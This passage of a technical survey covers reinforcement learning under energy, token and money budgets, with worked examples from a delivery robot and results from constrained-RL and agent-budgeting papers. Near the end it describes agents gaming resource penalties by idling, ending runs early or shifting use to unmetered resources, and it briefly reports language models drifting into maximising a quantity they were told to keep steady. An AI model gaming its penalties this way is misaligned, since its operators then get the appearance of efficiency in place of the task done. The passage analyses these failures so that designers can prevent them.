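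If the robot has 40 Wh on half of its days and 50 Wh on the other half, but can't tell which, it does best to accept every time. It then earns 8 on average. If it can see its charge, it earns 8.5.

There is a correct price, but it depends on the charge. Let V(b) be the value the robot can expect from later jobs with b Wh left. A job worth v that uses e Wh is worth taking if

v > V(b) − V(b − e)

In this example, V is 6 at 20 Wh or more and 0 below that. Using 30 Wh therefore lowers V by V(40) − V(10) = 6 in the first case and by V(50) − V(20) = 0 in the second. A constant penalty per Wh is a good approximation only when each job uses little energy compared with the supply.

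The robot also needs to know how much time is left. If it is too late for a second offer, V is zero at every charge, and a robot with 40 Wh should take the first job. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) plans repairs to sewer networks over several years. Its agent observes the condition of each part of the network, the fraction of the planning period that has passed and the fraction of the total budget that remains.

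### State augmentation

Adding such a quantity to the state is called state augmentation. The remaining supply b starts at the budget d, and after each step the program subtracts what the agent used:

b ← b − c

The agent then learns a value for each combination of situation and supply:

V(s, b) = max [r + γ × expected V(s′, b − c)]

The maximum is over the actions the agent has enough supply left to take, and s′ is the next situation. A hard limit on total consumption normally makes the right action depend on everything the agent has used so far. With b in the state, the agent no longer needs that history. The limit becomes one of the environment's rules, which leaves an ordinary decision problem that standard algorithms can handle.

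Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues prove in *Sauté RL* (2022) that, under mild conditions, the best policy depends only on the situation and the remaining budget. Their proof covers a version of the problem in which overspending carries a large penalty. They implement the method as a simulator wrapper that tracks the budget and changes the reward, so they could add it to several existing algorithms with almost no changes to the algorithms.

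The program can track b in the same way for a robot that can recharge. It adds the energy from the charger, up to the battery's capacity, and requires b to stay at or above zero at every step. This gives the constraint McMahan and Zhu study.

Because the budget is only the starting value of b, one policy can work with many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, although some episodes went over the limit. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably.

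### The cost in training data

State augmentation gives the agent more to learn. If the program records the charge to the nearest Wh, a 100 Wh battery turns each situation into 101 states. Some of these are rare in training because a competent robot seldom has only 3 Wh left in the middle of a round. Neural networks can generalise between similar charges, but Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that training with a multiplier may need less data.

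Some of this data is unnecessary, because the program can calculate the battery level for a new starting charge without repeating the drive. If a drive across town used 12 Wh when the robot started with 80 Wh, it will leave 48 Wh when the robot starts with 60 Wh. This holds as long as a low battery doesn't change how the robot moves.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use this fact in an algorithm for average limits. The algorithm has to estimate only how the original environment behaves. It adds the overspend so far, z, to the state, and trains on

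r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the overspend after the step. The function Φ is zero while the agent is within budget, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. Each further unit of overspending therefore costs little at first and more as the overspend grows, up to a fixed maximum. This works much like a multiplier, but the formula for the reward never changes during training. A multiplier does change it, which makes the values harder to learn.

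Yu and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the reward lost through learning and the total overspend both grow roughly as √T, so both averages per step shrink towards zero. The computation required grows as T to the power 2.5, so a run ten times as long needs about 316 times as much.

### Three ways to enforce the limit

An agent that can see its remaining supply can still choose an action that would use more than is left, so the designer also has to decide what happens in that case.

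| Method | What it guarantees | What the designer must know or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unaffordable actions | The agent never exceeds the limit | The most that each action can use |
| Penalise depletion | Nothing, unless the penalty is infinite | The size of the penalty |
| End the run at depletion | No consumption after depletion | Nothing, if the future is worth enough |

Removing actions gives the strongest guarantee. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, point out that an agent restricted this way can't exceed its budget if doing nothing uses none of it. But the delivery robot uses standby power even when idle, and a headwind can make a drive use more energy than expected. The robot also needs enough energy to return to the depot. If a job uses 30 Wh and the trip back takes 8 Wh, the program should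 offer the job only when the battery holds 38 Wh plus a margin for error.

This rule doesn't teach the robot to save energy. In the first example, 40 Wh is enough for the job worth 5, so the program lets the robot choose it. The robot still has to learn that the energy is worth more later.

Each year, one part of Fard and Yuan's agent chooses how much to spend, up to a cap that holds back the minimum required for every later year. Another part ranks the possible repairs, and an optimisation program selects repairs that fit within the year's budget. The printed formula for the budget takes the larger of the planned amount and the cap. It should take the smaller, because otherwise the cap becomes the least the agent can spend.

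A depletion penalty is easier to add when resource use is uncertain, but with a finite penalty the agent will still risk running out if the reward is high enough. If a job worth 5 carries a 1% risk of leaving the robot stranded, the robot takes it unless the penalty is above 500. Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches that of an infinite penalty. In practice, very large penalties can make neural networks harder to train. The researchers tested penalties from 0 to 100,000 on a task with an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 per step. The average score was 75 with no penalty, peaked at 84 with a penalty of 1,000 and fell to 76 with the largest.

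In that experiment, at least 95% of episodes stayed within the limit even with a penalty of zero. The agent stopped earning reward once it had spent its budget, so it still had a reason to avoid depletion. Ending the run when the budget runs out has the same effect, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty size.

Losing future reward doesn't deter an agent that has nothing left to earn. After its last delivery, the robot loses no reward if its battery goes flat on the way home. A time penalty makes this worse. At 0.05 per step, a 100-step drive home adds up to a penalty of 5, and the robot can avoid most of that by running its battery flat at once. The designer then needs a penalty for being stranded that is larger than the time penalty the robot would avoid.

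### Choosing a penalty for runs over the limit

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises each run that exceeds the limit. In the main version, the penalty is λ times the run's whole cost, not just the excess, and runs within the limit lose nothing.

Changing the penalty changes the kind of limit it represents. A fixed penalty for every run over the limit controls how often the agent exceeds it. A penalty on the excess alone controls the average size of the excess. An infinite penalty gives a hard limit.

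They also calculate a λ that is high enough to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below a chosen level α:

λ ≥ (best value with no limit − best value with a hard limit)/(α × limit)

For the delivery robot's four jobs, the best value is 30 with no limit and 27 with a limit of 100 Wh. If α is 1%, the formula gives λ ≥ 3 per Wh. A much smaller λ is enough when the robot knows exactly what each job uses, because doing all four jobs then scores 30 − 120λ, which is below 27 for any λ above 0.025. The formula's λ is higher because the penalty must also deter plans that exceed the limit only rarely.

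### Tests with accumulated costs

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea with two learning algorithms. Safe DQN learns a value for each action and relies on the penalty to discourage the agent from exceeding the limit. Safe SAC also learns a policy and predicts future costs. It chooses only actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted cost stays within the limit.

The simplest test was an 8 × 8 grid with 18 pits. The agent earned 100 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step, and moved at random 5% of the time. Every pit used between 1 and 1.5 of a separate budget of 2, so the agent could usually enter only one without exceeding the budget. The short route crossed several pits, and the safe route was much longer.

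Over five training runs, both algorithms met the budget on average after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. One earlier method for constrained problems earned more but used over twice the budget, and another learned more slowly and never met the budget. The comparison used average costs, so it doesn't show how many individual episodes went over budget.

Removing parts of Safe SAC showed that the agent needed both the added state and the penalty to do well on the grid. On a simulated highway, where the budget limited fast driving in the right-hand lane, the version without the penalty met the limit but was too cautious. The best penalty weight also depended on the task. On the grid, weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, while 0.001 had almost no effect. On the highway, 1 worked well, and higher weights prevented nearly all violations but reduced reward. The full method starts with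 a high weight and lowers it by 5% when recent episodes all stayed within the limit.

Safe DQN was less successful on larger problems. It failed to learn to merge into traffic, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the size of the enlarged state space. In another task, which allowed the agent only eight steps in a puddle, Safe DQN always stayed within the limit but never reached the goal. Safe SAC succeeded at both tasks, so state augmentation can work on larger problems, but not with every algorithm.

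### What happens when the budget is hidden

Sootla and colleagues tested more directly whether seeing the remaining budget helps. One task was to balance a double pendulum, a pole with a second pole hinged to its end, while limiting the time it spent near an unsafe angle. When they removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the policy stayed well below the limit and scored much worse. Without that information, it had to be cautious all the time, even when there was budget to spare.

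Hiding the budget did little harm in a simpler task with a single pendulum. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount by any given time in each episode. A robot whose work varies needs a battery reading, but one that drives the same route every morning may be able to estimate its remaining charge from the time.

In a robotic arm task with a budget of 10, Sootla and colleagues compared their method with two that limit only the average. The comparison used episodes from training.

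| Method | Mean cost | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 9.95 | 13.18 |
| Multiplier | 6.44 | 14.85 |
| Remaining budget in the state, with a penalty | 4.51 | 9.12 |

The methods' task scores were within 1% of each other. All three stayed within the budget on average, but only the last did so in at least 99% of episodes. On harder navigation tasks, the agent still exceeded the limit in a few episodes even with this method, as expected with a finite penalty.

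The method also doesn't prevent overspending while the agent is learning. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, addresses this by changing the budget during training.

### A hard rule and a soft penalty for insulin doses

Mguni and colleagues compared a hard resource rule with a penalty in a simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes for 24 hours, the agent could give fast-acting or long-acting insulin, or do nothing. The aim was to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The budget was 40 doses a day, at most 12 of them fast-acting.

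With the hard rule, the agent saw how many doses remained, and the program blocked any dose over the budget. In the other version, the agent received a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of the resource it used. It had no limit and couldn't see a remaining budget.

| | Hard rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doses per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with glucose in range | 91.04% | 96.67% |
| Total reward | −28.27 | −28.99 |

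With the penalty, the agent used more than twice the budget, and the share of the day with glucose in range was 5.6 percentage points higher. Glucose never fell below the range in either version. The policy trained with the penalty is unusable if 40 doses is a real limit, but an owner might well choose it if the limit is only a preference.

Mguni and colleagues argue that a penalty can't guarantee the limit at any weight they could realistically tune. This is true if the limit must hold on every run, but they tested only one weight, and a higher one would probably have reduced the number of doses. The agent with the penalty also couldn't see a budget, so the comparison changed two things at once. The results come from one training run per version, on one virtual patient.

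An agent can see its remaining budget and still use it poorly. Another version of the agent had the same information and hard rule, but a single network set both kinds of dose at every step, whereas the original agent first decided whether to act and which kind of insulin to use. Without that separate decision, time in range fell to 61%. In one test episode, the agent gave no insulin for more than six hours while glucose rose to 255, although it still had all 40 doses.

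### Keeping the supply in a healthy range

If a robot can recharge, its designer can reward it for keeping its battery at a healthy level instead of penalizing energy use. The idea comes from homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar near suitable levels. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses homeostasis to explain why food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one.

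They define a drive D, which measures how far the animal's internal state is from its ideal, and make the reward equal to the reduction in D:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For the delivery robot, D could be zero between 40 and 90 Wh and grow by 1 for each Wh outside that range. Driving from 80 Wh down to 50 would then bring no penalty, driving from 40 down to 10 would bring a penalty of 30, and recharging from 10 to 40 would earn a reward of 30. An ordinary energy penalty would be the same for both drives, and recharging would earn nothing directly.

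With a discount factor γ below 1, the total of these rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The agent therefore does best by staying in the healthy range as much as possible, and gives more weight to the near future. Without discounting, everything between the first and last values cancels out. A robot could then spend the whole day almost flat and still get the full reward by recharging in the evening. Yu and colleagues rely on the same cancellation in their reward, but for them it is an advantage, because only the final overspend matters for a total budget.

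An agent that sees its charge and is penalized enough for being stranded can, in principle, learn to recharge without a reward for doing so. When the consequences are far in the future, the homeostatic reward helps by giving the robot a reason to act sooner. With γ = 0.99 and one-minute steps, a penalty for being stranded in three hours is discounted to only 16% of its size. But because the homeostatic reward depends on the charge, it can also make the robot turn down a good job that would leave the battery at 30 Wh, even if there is a charger next door.

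The shape of D matters because, if the ideal is exactly 60 Wh, a robot with a full battery earns reward for wasting 40 Wh. Making the ideal a range avoids most of this problem, but waste within the range is still unpenalized, so the designer may want to keep a small penalty per Wh of electricity used.

These objectives suit an agent that works indefinitely, can recharge and doesn't know what jobs will come next. They fit poorly with a monthly allowance or a fixed number of tokens, where anything left at the end has no value, so the agent should be free to use it all.

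An agent may also fail to stay within a healthy range even when it's told the range. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long tasks in which they had to keep quantities near a target. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they began to maximise a quantity they were supposed to keep steady, and they usually didn't recover. The experiment tested existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a designer trained an agent on a homeostatic reward.

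## Using records of past consumption to plan and pace spending

A robot's battery gauge shows how much energy is left, but not how much the next job will use. To estimate that, the operator needs records of earlier jobs. These records help the operator decide how many jobs to plan for the day, and how selective the robot should be about which jobs it takes if it uses energy faster than planned.

### What to record

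A useful record holds the task, the conditions, the forecast, the actual consumption, the outcome and the supply left. Here is one day of the delivery robot's log:

| Job | Conditions | Forecast | Actual use | Outcome | Charge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry, 14 °C | 20 Wh | 18 Wh | Delivered | 82 Wh |
| 2 | Dry, 12 °C, heavy parcel | 20 Wh | 22 Wh | Delivered | 60 Wh |
| 3 | Rain, 9 °C | 20 Wh | 26 Wh | Abandoned at a closed road | 34 Wh |
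| 4 | Rain, 8 °C | 20 Wh | 19 Wh | Delivered | 15 Wh |

Planning the day requires the average energy per attempt, which was 21.3 Wh. The three deliveries averaged 19.7 Wh, so the forecast would look about right in a log of successes alone. Counting failed attempts, the robot used 28.3 Wh for every parcel it delivered.

The log shows only that job 3 would have needed more than 26 Wh to finish. Similarly, when a language model's run stops at a token limit, the log shows only that the task needed more tokens than the limit. If such runs are counted as complete, hard tasks will seem to need less energy or fewer tokens than they do.

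The battery's remaining charge is a check on the meter. If the charge falls by more than the recorded jobs used, the meter is missing some consumption, such as standby power.

### How many jobs fit in the battery

Suppose past jobs averaged 20 Wh, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 Wh. The battery holds 100 Wh, and the operator reserves 10 Wh for the trip home, which leaves 90 Wh for jobs. Four jobs use 80 Wh on average, so they seem to fit.

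If the amounts of energy the jobs use are independent, high and low amounts partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 4 × √4 = 8 Wh. The 90 Wh limit is then 1.25 standard deviations above the average. If the amounts are also roughly normally distributed, the robot uses some of its reserve on about 11% of days.

If a single cause such as cold weather raises or lowers all the consumption figures together, their deviations don't cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is then 4 × 4 = 16 Wh, and the risk is about 27%.

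| Plan | Average use | Risk if costs are independent | Risk if costs move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 jobs | 60 Wh | Less than 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 4 jobs | 80 Wh | 11% | 27% |

An operator who accepts a risk of 5% should therefore plan three jobs in either case. For costs that are partly related, the standard deviation of the total for n jobs is

σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

where σ is the standard deviation for one job and r is the correlation between jobs. With r = 0.5, the risk for four jobs is about 21%, much closer to the result for costs that move together than to the independent one.

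These figures also assume that the average is exact. If it comes from only ten past jobs, the error in the average raises the risk in the independent case from about 11% to about 15%.

Recording the conditions can remove much of the uncertainty. Suppose every job uses 16 Wh on warm days and 24 Wh on cold days, and half the days are cold. The average is still 20 Wh and the standard deviation is still 4 Wh. But four jobs use 64 Wh on a warm day and 96 Wh on a cold day, and 96 Wh leaves too little energy to get home. A plan of four jobs therefore fails on half of all days. If the log includes the temperature, the operator can plan four jobs on warm days and three on cold days.

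The robot can also wait until it has finished three jobs before deciding whether to start a fourth. In the independent case, a job uses less than 26.6 Wh 95% of the time, so the robot can start one with a 5% risk if it has at least 36.6 Wh left. It will have that much after three jobs on about 69% of days, and on those days a fixed plan of three jobs would miss the chance to do a fourth.

### Forecasting tokens

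The same calculation is harder for software agents because their consumption varies more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a 2026 analysis of coding agents, found that the most expensive runs of a problem generally used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and that token use varied most on costly problems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a more extreme case, a 30-fold difference between two runs of the same prompt.

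In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting program on agents' records. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six language models. Each call to a language model usually includes the conversation so far, so a step that adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation adds 20,000 tokens in total to the next 20 calls. The program therefore forecasts the number of calls and the growth of the conversation as well as the other costs, and updates its forecast after each call.

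On software tasks with GPT-5.4, the program's forecast before a run missed the total by 144,000 tokens on average, and the agent's own forecast missed by 152,000. During the run, the average error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 80,000 for the program and 126,000 for the agent. Errors shrink as less of the run remains, but the program's advantage also grew. Across all models and tasks, the program's forecasts were slightly worse than the best alternative before the run and 28% better once calls had finished.

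Ouyang and colleagues then replayed old runs with different stopping rules. A rule based on the forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed limit and let the same number of runs reach their recorded end. This doesn't show that the agents solved as many tasks, because a run can reach its end without a correct solution.

Agents tend to underestimate how much more of a resource they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to forecast this partway through four kinds of task. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. On runs that later failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping when a model declared its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

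### Pacing with a running price

Pacing corrects the plan while the agent works. The robot keeps a price per Wh, λ, and updates it after each period, such as an hour or a day:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(use − allowance))

This is the multiplier update from training, continued during operation. Suppose λ starts at 0.20, the step size η is 0.01 and the allowance is 20 Wh. If the robot uses 26 Wh, λ rises to 0.26. If it then uses 18 Wh, λ falls to 0.24. A job worth 5 that uses 20 Wh yields 0.25 per Wh, so the robot would take it when λ is 0.20, decline it at 0.26 and take it again at 0.24.

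Over the two periods, the robot used 44 Wh against an allowance of 40 Wh, so the price rose by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Until the price reaches zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total overspend, so it records past consumption in a single number.

The allowance can vary between periods. If the best jobs come on Fridays, a flat daily allowance may let the energy penalty fall earlier in the week, and the robot then does minor jobs with energy it will need on Friday. The operator can use the log to set a larger allowance for Fridays and smaller ones for other days.

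Another rule uses the ratio of the share of the budget left to the share of time left. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026), which studies how to choose who receives a costly treatment, divides a base price by this ratio. With 40% of the budget and 50% of the time left, the ratio is 0.8, so a base price of 0.20 rises to 0.25. The rule suits a budget with a fixed end date, but the paper describes it as a heuristic and offers no guarantee that it converges.

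Advertisers pace their spending in a similar way when they bid in repeated auctions. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the advertiser scales each item's value by a multiplier and updates the multiplier after each round. Simple scaling does not work when the advertiser bids for several units at once, because the best bid may depend on the value of every unit.

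### The monitoring problem

A robot that chooses between jobs can weigh each one against the current penalty for using a resource, but a neural network that controls movement has to learn how to respond to that penalty. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) train one policy for many penalty levels and then let the penalty change during operation.

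They motivate this with a monitoring problem that has three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, the agent must go to R₁ or R₂. From either, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at R₁ and a third at R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. One solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

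No weighted sum of rewards singles out this policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at R₀, λ₁ at R₁ and λ₂ at R₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent earns most by returning to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. That leaves too little time for the other two places.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent earns most by staying at that place forever.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is equally good, including those that never visit R₂.

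Adjusting the weights during training makes the policy switch between behaviours that are right only on average, as with the delivery robot's average limit of 80 Wh.

### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep the switching but have it happen during operation. In training, they add the multipliers to the state, alongside the agent's situation. They sample many combinations of situation and multipliers, and train the policy on the weighted reward for each combination. The trained policy can then respond to any multipliers in the range sampled in training.

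In operation, the policy no longer changes. The multipliers start at zero, and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps in each round. After each round, the program raises the multiplier of any place where the agent spent less time than required and lowers the others. In the three-place example, the agent alternated between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. Neither behavior alone meets the requirements, but over 1,000 rounds the agent spent a third of its time at R₁.

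A standard method that kept retraining the policy as the multipliers changed also got the average right, but it responded slowly. In one case, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier crossed 1. A policy that has already learned the response to each multiplier can switch at once, so its temporary violations are smaller.

A larger test had four regions, which the agent had to occupy for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements.

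### A long-run guarantee and a finite battery

The theorem behind the method assumes that some policy meets every requirement by a margin, that the rewards are bounded, and that the average measured in each round is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. A second version relaxes the last assumption if the rounds are long enough. The method also requires the best policy for each multiplier, which a trained neural network only approximates.

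Under these conditions, the long-run average meets every requirement with probability 1. The expected average reward is at most

ηB²/2

below the best possible, where B is the largest difference between a step's measured amount and its requirement. The result also covers energy, since a limit on use is a requirement with the sign reversed.

For one battery, this guarantee is too weak. Suppose the delivery robot has an allowance of 20 Wh per period, can use at most 40, and never sees a job that earns more than 0.5 per Wh. With η = 0.01, λ can't rise above 0.7, because the robot takes no jobs once λ passes 0.5. If λ started at 0.20, the total overspend can't exceed

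(0.7 − 0.2)/0.01 = 50 Wh

Overspending by 50 Wh adds only 0.05 Wh per period over 1,000 periods, so it has little effect on the long-run average. But 50 Wh is half a battery, and a robot stranded in the first week can't make up for it by saving energy later.

A smaller η tightens the guaranteed limit on lost reward but allows more overspending. At 0.001, the limit falls from 2 units per period to 0.2, while the possible overspend grows to 320 Wh. Starting the multiplier at zero adds to the risk, because the agent initially has no penalty for using energy. An operator with good records can instead start it at a value that worked on similar days.

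The price also cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, using less than the allowance earns no further credit, even though the unused energy is still in the battery. For a finite supply, the robot needs to observe its actual charge as well as the price, and its program must still block jobs that would leave too little charge to get home.

### Bandits with knapsacks

Pacing is harder when the agent doesn't yet know how much reward each option earns or how much of the budget it uses, because finding out also uses up the budget. In 2013, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Robert Kleinberg and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced this problem as "bandits with knapsacks". In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between options and learns their rewards only by trying them. The knapsack is the budget that each try draws on.

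Suppose the robot can serve two districts. A trip to the first earns 5 and uses 25 Wh, and a trip to the second earns 4 and uses 10 Wh. An ordinary bandit algorithm would learn to prefer the first. With 1,000 Wh, however, the robot can make 40 trips to the first district and earn 200, or 100 trips to the second and earn 400. If it has time for only 60 trips, the best plan is 26 trips to the first and 34 to the second, which earns 266. The agent has to find this mix before it uses too much energy on experiments.

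One of the 2013 algorithms keeps a weight for each resource and picks the option with the highest estimated reward relative to its weighted consumption. Its estimates are optimistic for options it has rarely tried. As it collects more data, the estimates become less optimistic and the agent stops trying options that are clearly worse.

The original problem assumes conditions stay the same. If they can change, no algorithm can reliably determine how much to save. Suppose energy earns 1 unit per Wh this season and either 2 units or nothing next season, and the robot has enough work in each season to use its whole budget. If it can't predict which will happen, the most it can guarantee is two-thirds of what it would earn if it knew in advance, and it does this by using two-thirds of its energy now. Records of earlier years may improve on this by showing which outcome is likely.

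*Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) measures performance against a rule that can change over time. This is a stricter comparison than the one it reports in earlier work, which used the best rule that stays the same throughout.

### Energy-neutral sensors

A sensor with a solar panel can recharge its battery. In the 2000s, Aman Kansal and colleagues worked on making such sensors energy-neutral, meaning that they use no more energy over time than they harvest. The battery then only has to cover periods with little or no sunlight, such as nights and cloudy days.

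Suppose a sensor harvests 6 Wh a day and draws 1 W when awake and 0.05 W when asleep. It can draw an average of 6/24 = 0.25 W, so it can be awake 21% of the time. If it harvests energy for 12 hours a day, the battery must supply about 3 Wh overnight. On a day when it harvests only 3 Wh, the sensor can be awake just 8% of the time unless it draws on stored energy.

A solar-powered sensor can use its own records to forecast how much energy it will harvest, taking an average for each time of day that gives recent days more weight. When the harvest differs from the forecast, the sensor adjusts how long it stays awake. Spending less than it harvests can waste energy, because a full battery can't store the next day's sunshine. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) studies budgets that refill.

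### Rewards based on the shortest correct answer

Records can also set the reward during training. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, store the length h of the shortest correct answer that a language model has given to each problem so far. A new answer of n tokens receives a length score based on

f = cos(min(πn/2h, π))

which is positive for answers shorter than the record, zero at the record and negative for longer ones. For correct answers, the score can't fall below −0.7. For wrong answers, it can't rise above zero. The total reward adds 1 if the answer is correct. With a record of 500 tokens:

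| Answer length | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 167 tokens | 1.87 | 0 |
| 500 tokens | 1.00 | 0 |
| 750 tokens | 0.30 | −0.71 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.30 | −1.00 |

A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Until the model first solves a problem, there is no record and the length score is zero.

Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 2,000 mathematics problems, going through the set five times. Across three test sets, the average answer length fell from 7,710 to 3,937 tokens, and accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.2%. The same training without the length score reduced the average to 5,674 tokens and raised accuracy to 66.0%. The length score therefore accounts for less than half of the reduction in tokens, and accuracy was almost 4 percentage points lower with it than without it.

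As answers became shorter, the model set new records, which increased the pressure to shorten them further. The record can only fall, so one lucky guess can set a target that the model can't reach by sound reasoning.

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of record less strictly. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 if it is no more than 10% longer than the record and 0.5 otherwise, while a wrong answer receives 0. The method also changes GRPO's rescaling so that problems the model rarely solves have more influence on training. On the same DeepSeek model, answers became 65.5% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by about 1 to 4 points on all five mathematics test sets.

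The partial credit was essential, because when long correct answers earned nothing, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell to 43.6%, from 81.0% before training. Bian and colleagues didn't compare their method with similar training that lacked the record, so it is unclear how much the record contributed.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) gives a reason to doubt budgets based on past consumption. It set a length budget for each problem from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. On saved data, this rewarded shorter correct answers as intended. But in training, a single length penalty for all problems did better on a set of competition problems than every version of the individual budgets.

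### Budget-aware tool use

An agent can also use records within a single task. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions that required web searches. After each search or page visit, their Budget Tracker adds a note to the conversation showing how many calls the model has used and how many remain. At the start, it also advises the model on how to search with different amounts of budget. The model needs no extra training.

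On a set of difficult questions called BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these results:

| Version | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent did about as well as it did without the tracker at a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. When the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent cost more with the tracker because it used more of its budget. Without the tracker, the agent made only 14 searches when it was allowed 100, so knowing that budget remains can matter as much as knowing that it is running out.

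A fuller system, BATS, keeps a plan that lists completed, failed and partial steps so that the agent doesn't repeat a fruitless search. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it and decides whether to continue, try another approach or stop. BATS scored 24.6% with 100 calls per tool. A version that stopped after its first verified answer scored 18.7%, so using the remaining calls for new attempts accounted for much of the gain. Removing the plan from that version lowered the score to 17.0%.

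Later systems account for more than one resource. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks both tool calls and tokens under hard limits. It deducts a tool call from the budget only if the call succeeds, which could understate spending where a provider also charges for failed calls. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a budget in money and gives the agent the prices of the available tools and the full history of the task.

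### When old records mislead

Records describe what a particular policy used under particular conditions. Suppose the operator retrains the delivery robot to drive faster, and each job now uses 26 Wh instead of 20. Based on the old records, the operator would still plan four jobs, but four now need 104 Wh, more than the battery holds. The log should therefore include the policy version, and the operator should keep a larger reserve until there are records for the new version.

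TokenCast shows how much such changes can matter. On a kind of task missing from its records, its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 1.47 times that of the agent's own forecasts. With data from 20 tasks of the new kind, the ratio fell to 0.85. With an unfamiliar language model, its forecasts for single calls were slightly worse than using that model's median past cost, but with data from 20 tasks they were slightly better.

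Gradual changes, such as an ageing battery or the start of winter, call for a forecast that gives recent jobs more weight:

forecast ← forecast + a(actual − forecast)

If average energy use rises from 20 Wh to 26 Wh per job, a forecast with a = 0.1 reaches about 23.9 Wh after ten jobs, while one with a = 0.3 reaches 25.8 Wh. But random variation also moves the faster forecast more, by about 1.7 Wh compared with 0.9 Wh for the slower one when the standard deviation is 4 Wh per job.

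The robot's own choices also affect its records. When the price is high, it accepts only jobs that earn a lot per Wh, so the log may contain mostly short, easy trips. If the price then falls, the robot starts taking jobs that use more energy than the old average predicts. Overestimates can last longer. If the robot's only trip to a hilly district happened on an icy day and used 35 Wh, it may avoid that district and never record a trip that uses less energy. Occasionally trying such a job, on a day with energy to spare, can correct the forecast.

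## How agents exploit resource penalties

An agent can reduce its resource penalty without becoming more efficient by doing nothing, ending the run early, or shifting its consumption to something that isn't metered. If time isn't penalized, the agent may prolong the run instead.

These forms of gaming have two possible causes. Sometimes the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended one, so more training only reinforces it, and the designer has to change the reward. In other cases the intended behaviour would score higher, but the agent settles on something worse before it has learned the task. The reward may then be sound, and the designer needs to change the training. Designers can often tell which cause applies by calculating the score of each behaviour by hand.

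### Doing nothing

At the start of training, an agent acts more or less at random and rarely succeeds. The penalty lowers its reward every time it makes an effort, and the effort earns almost nothing, so the easiest way to increase its reward is to make less effort.

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for simulated pedestrians. In their basic model, a person moving at v metres per second uses

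2.23 + 1.26v²

joules per second for each kilogram of body weight. The first term is the cost of standing, and the second is the extra cost of walking. Energy per metre is lowest at 1.33 metres per second, close to normal walking speed. It therefore seems reasonable to make the reward the negative of energy use and end the episode when the pedestrian reaches the goal.

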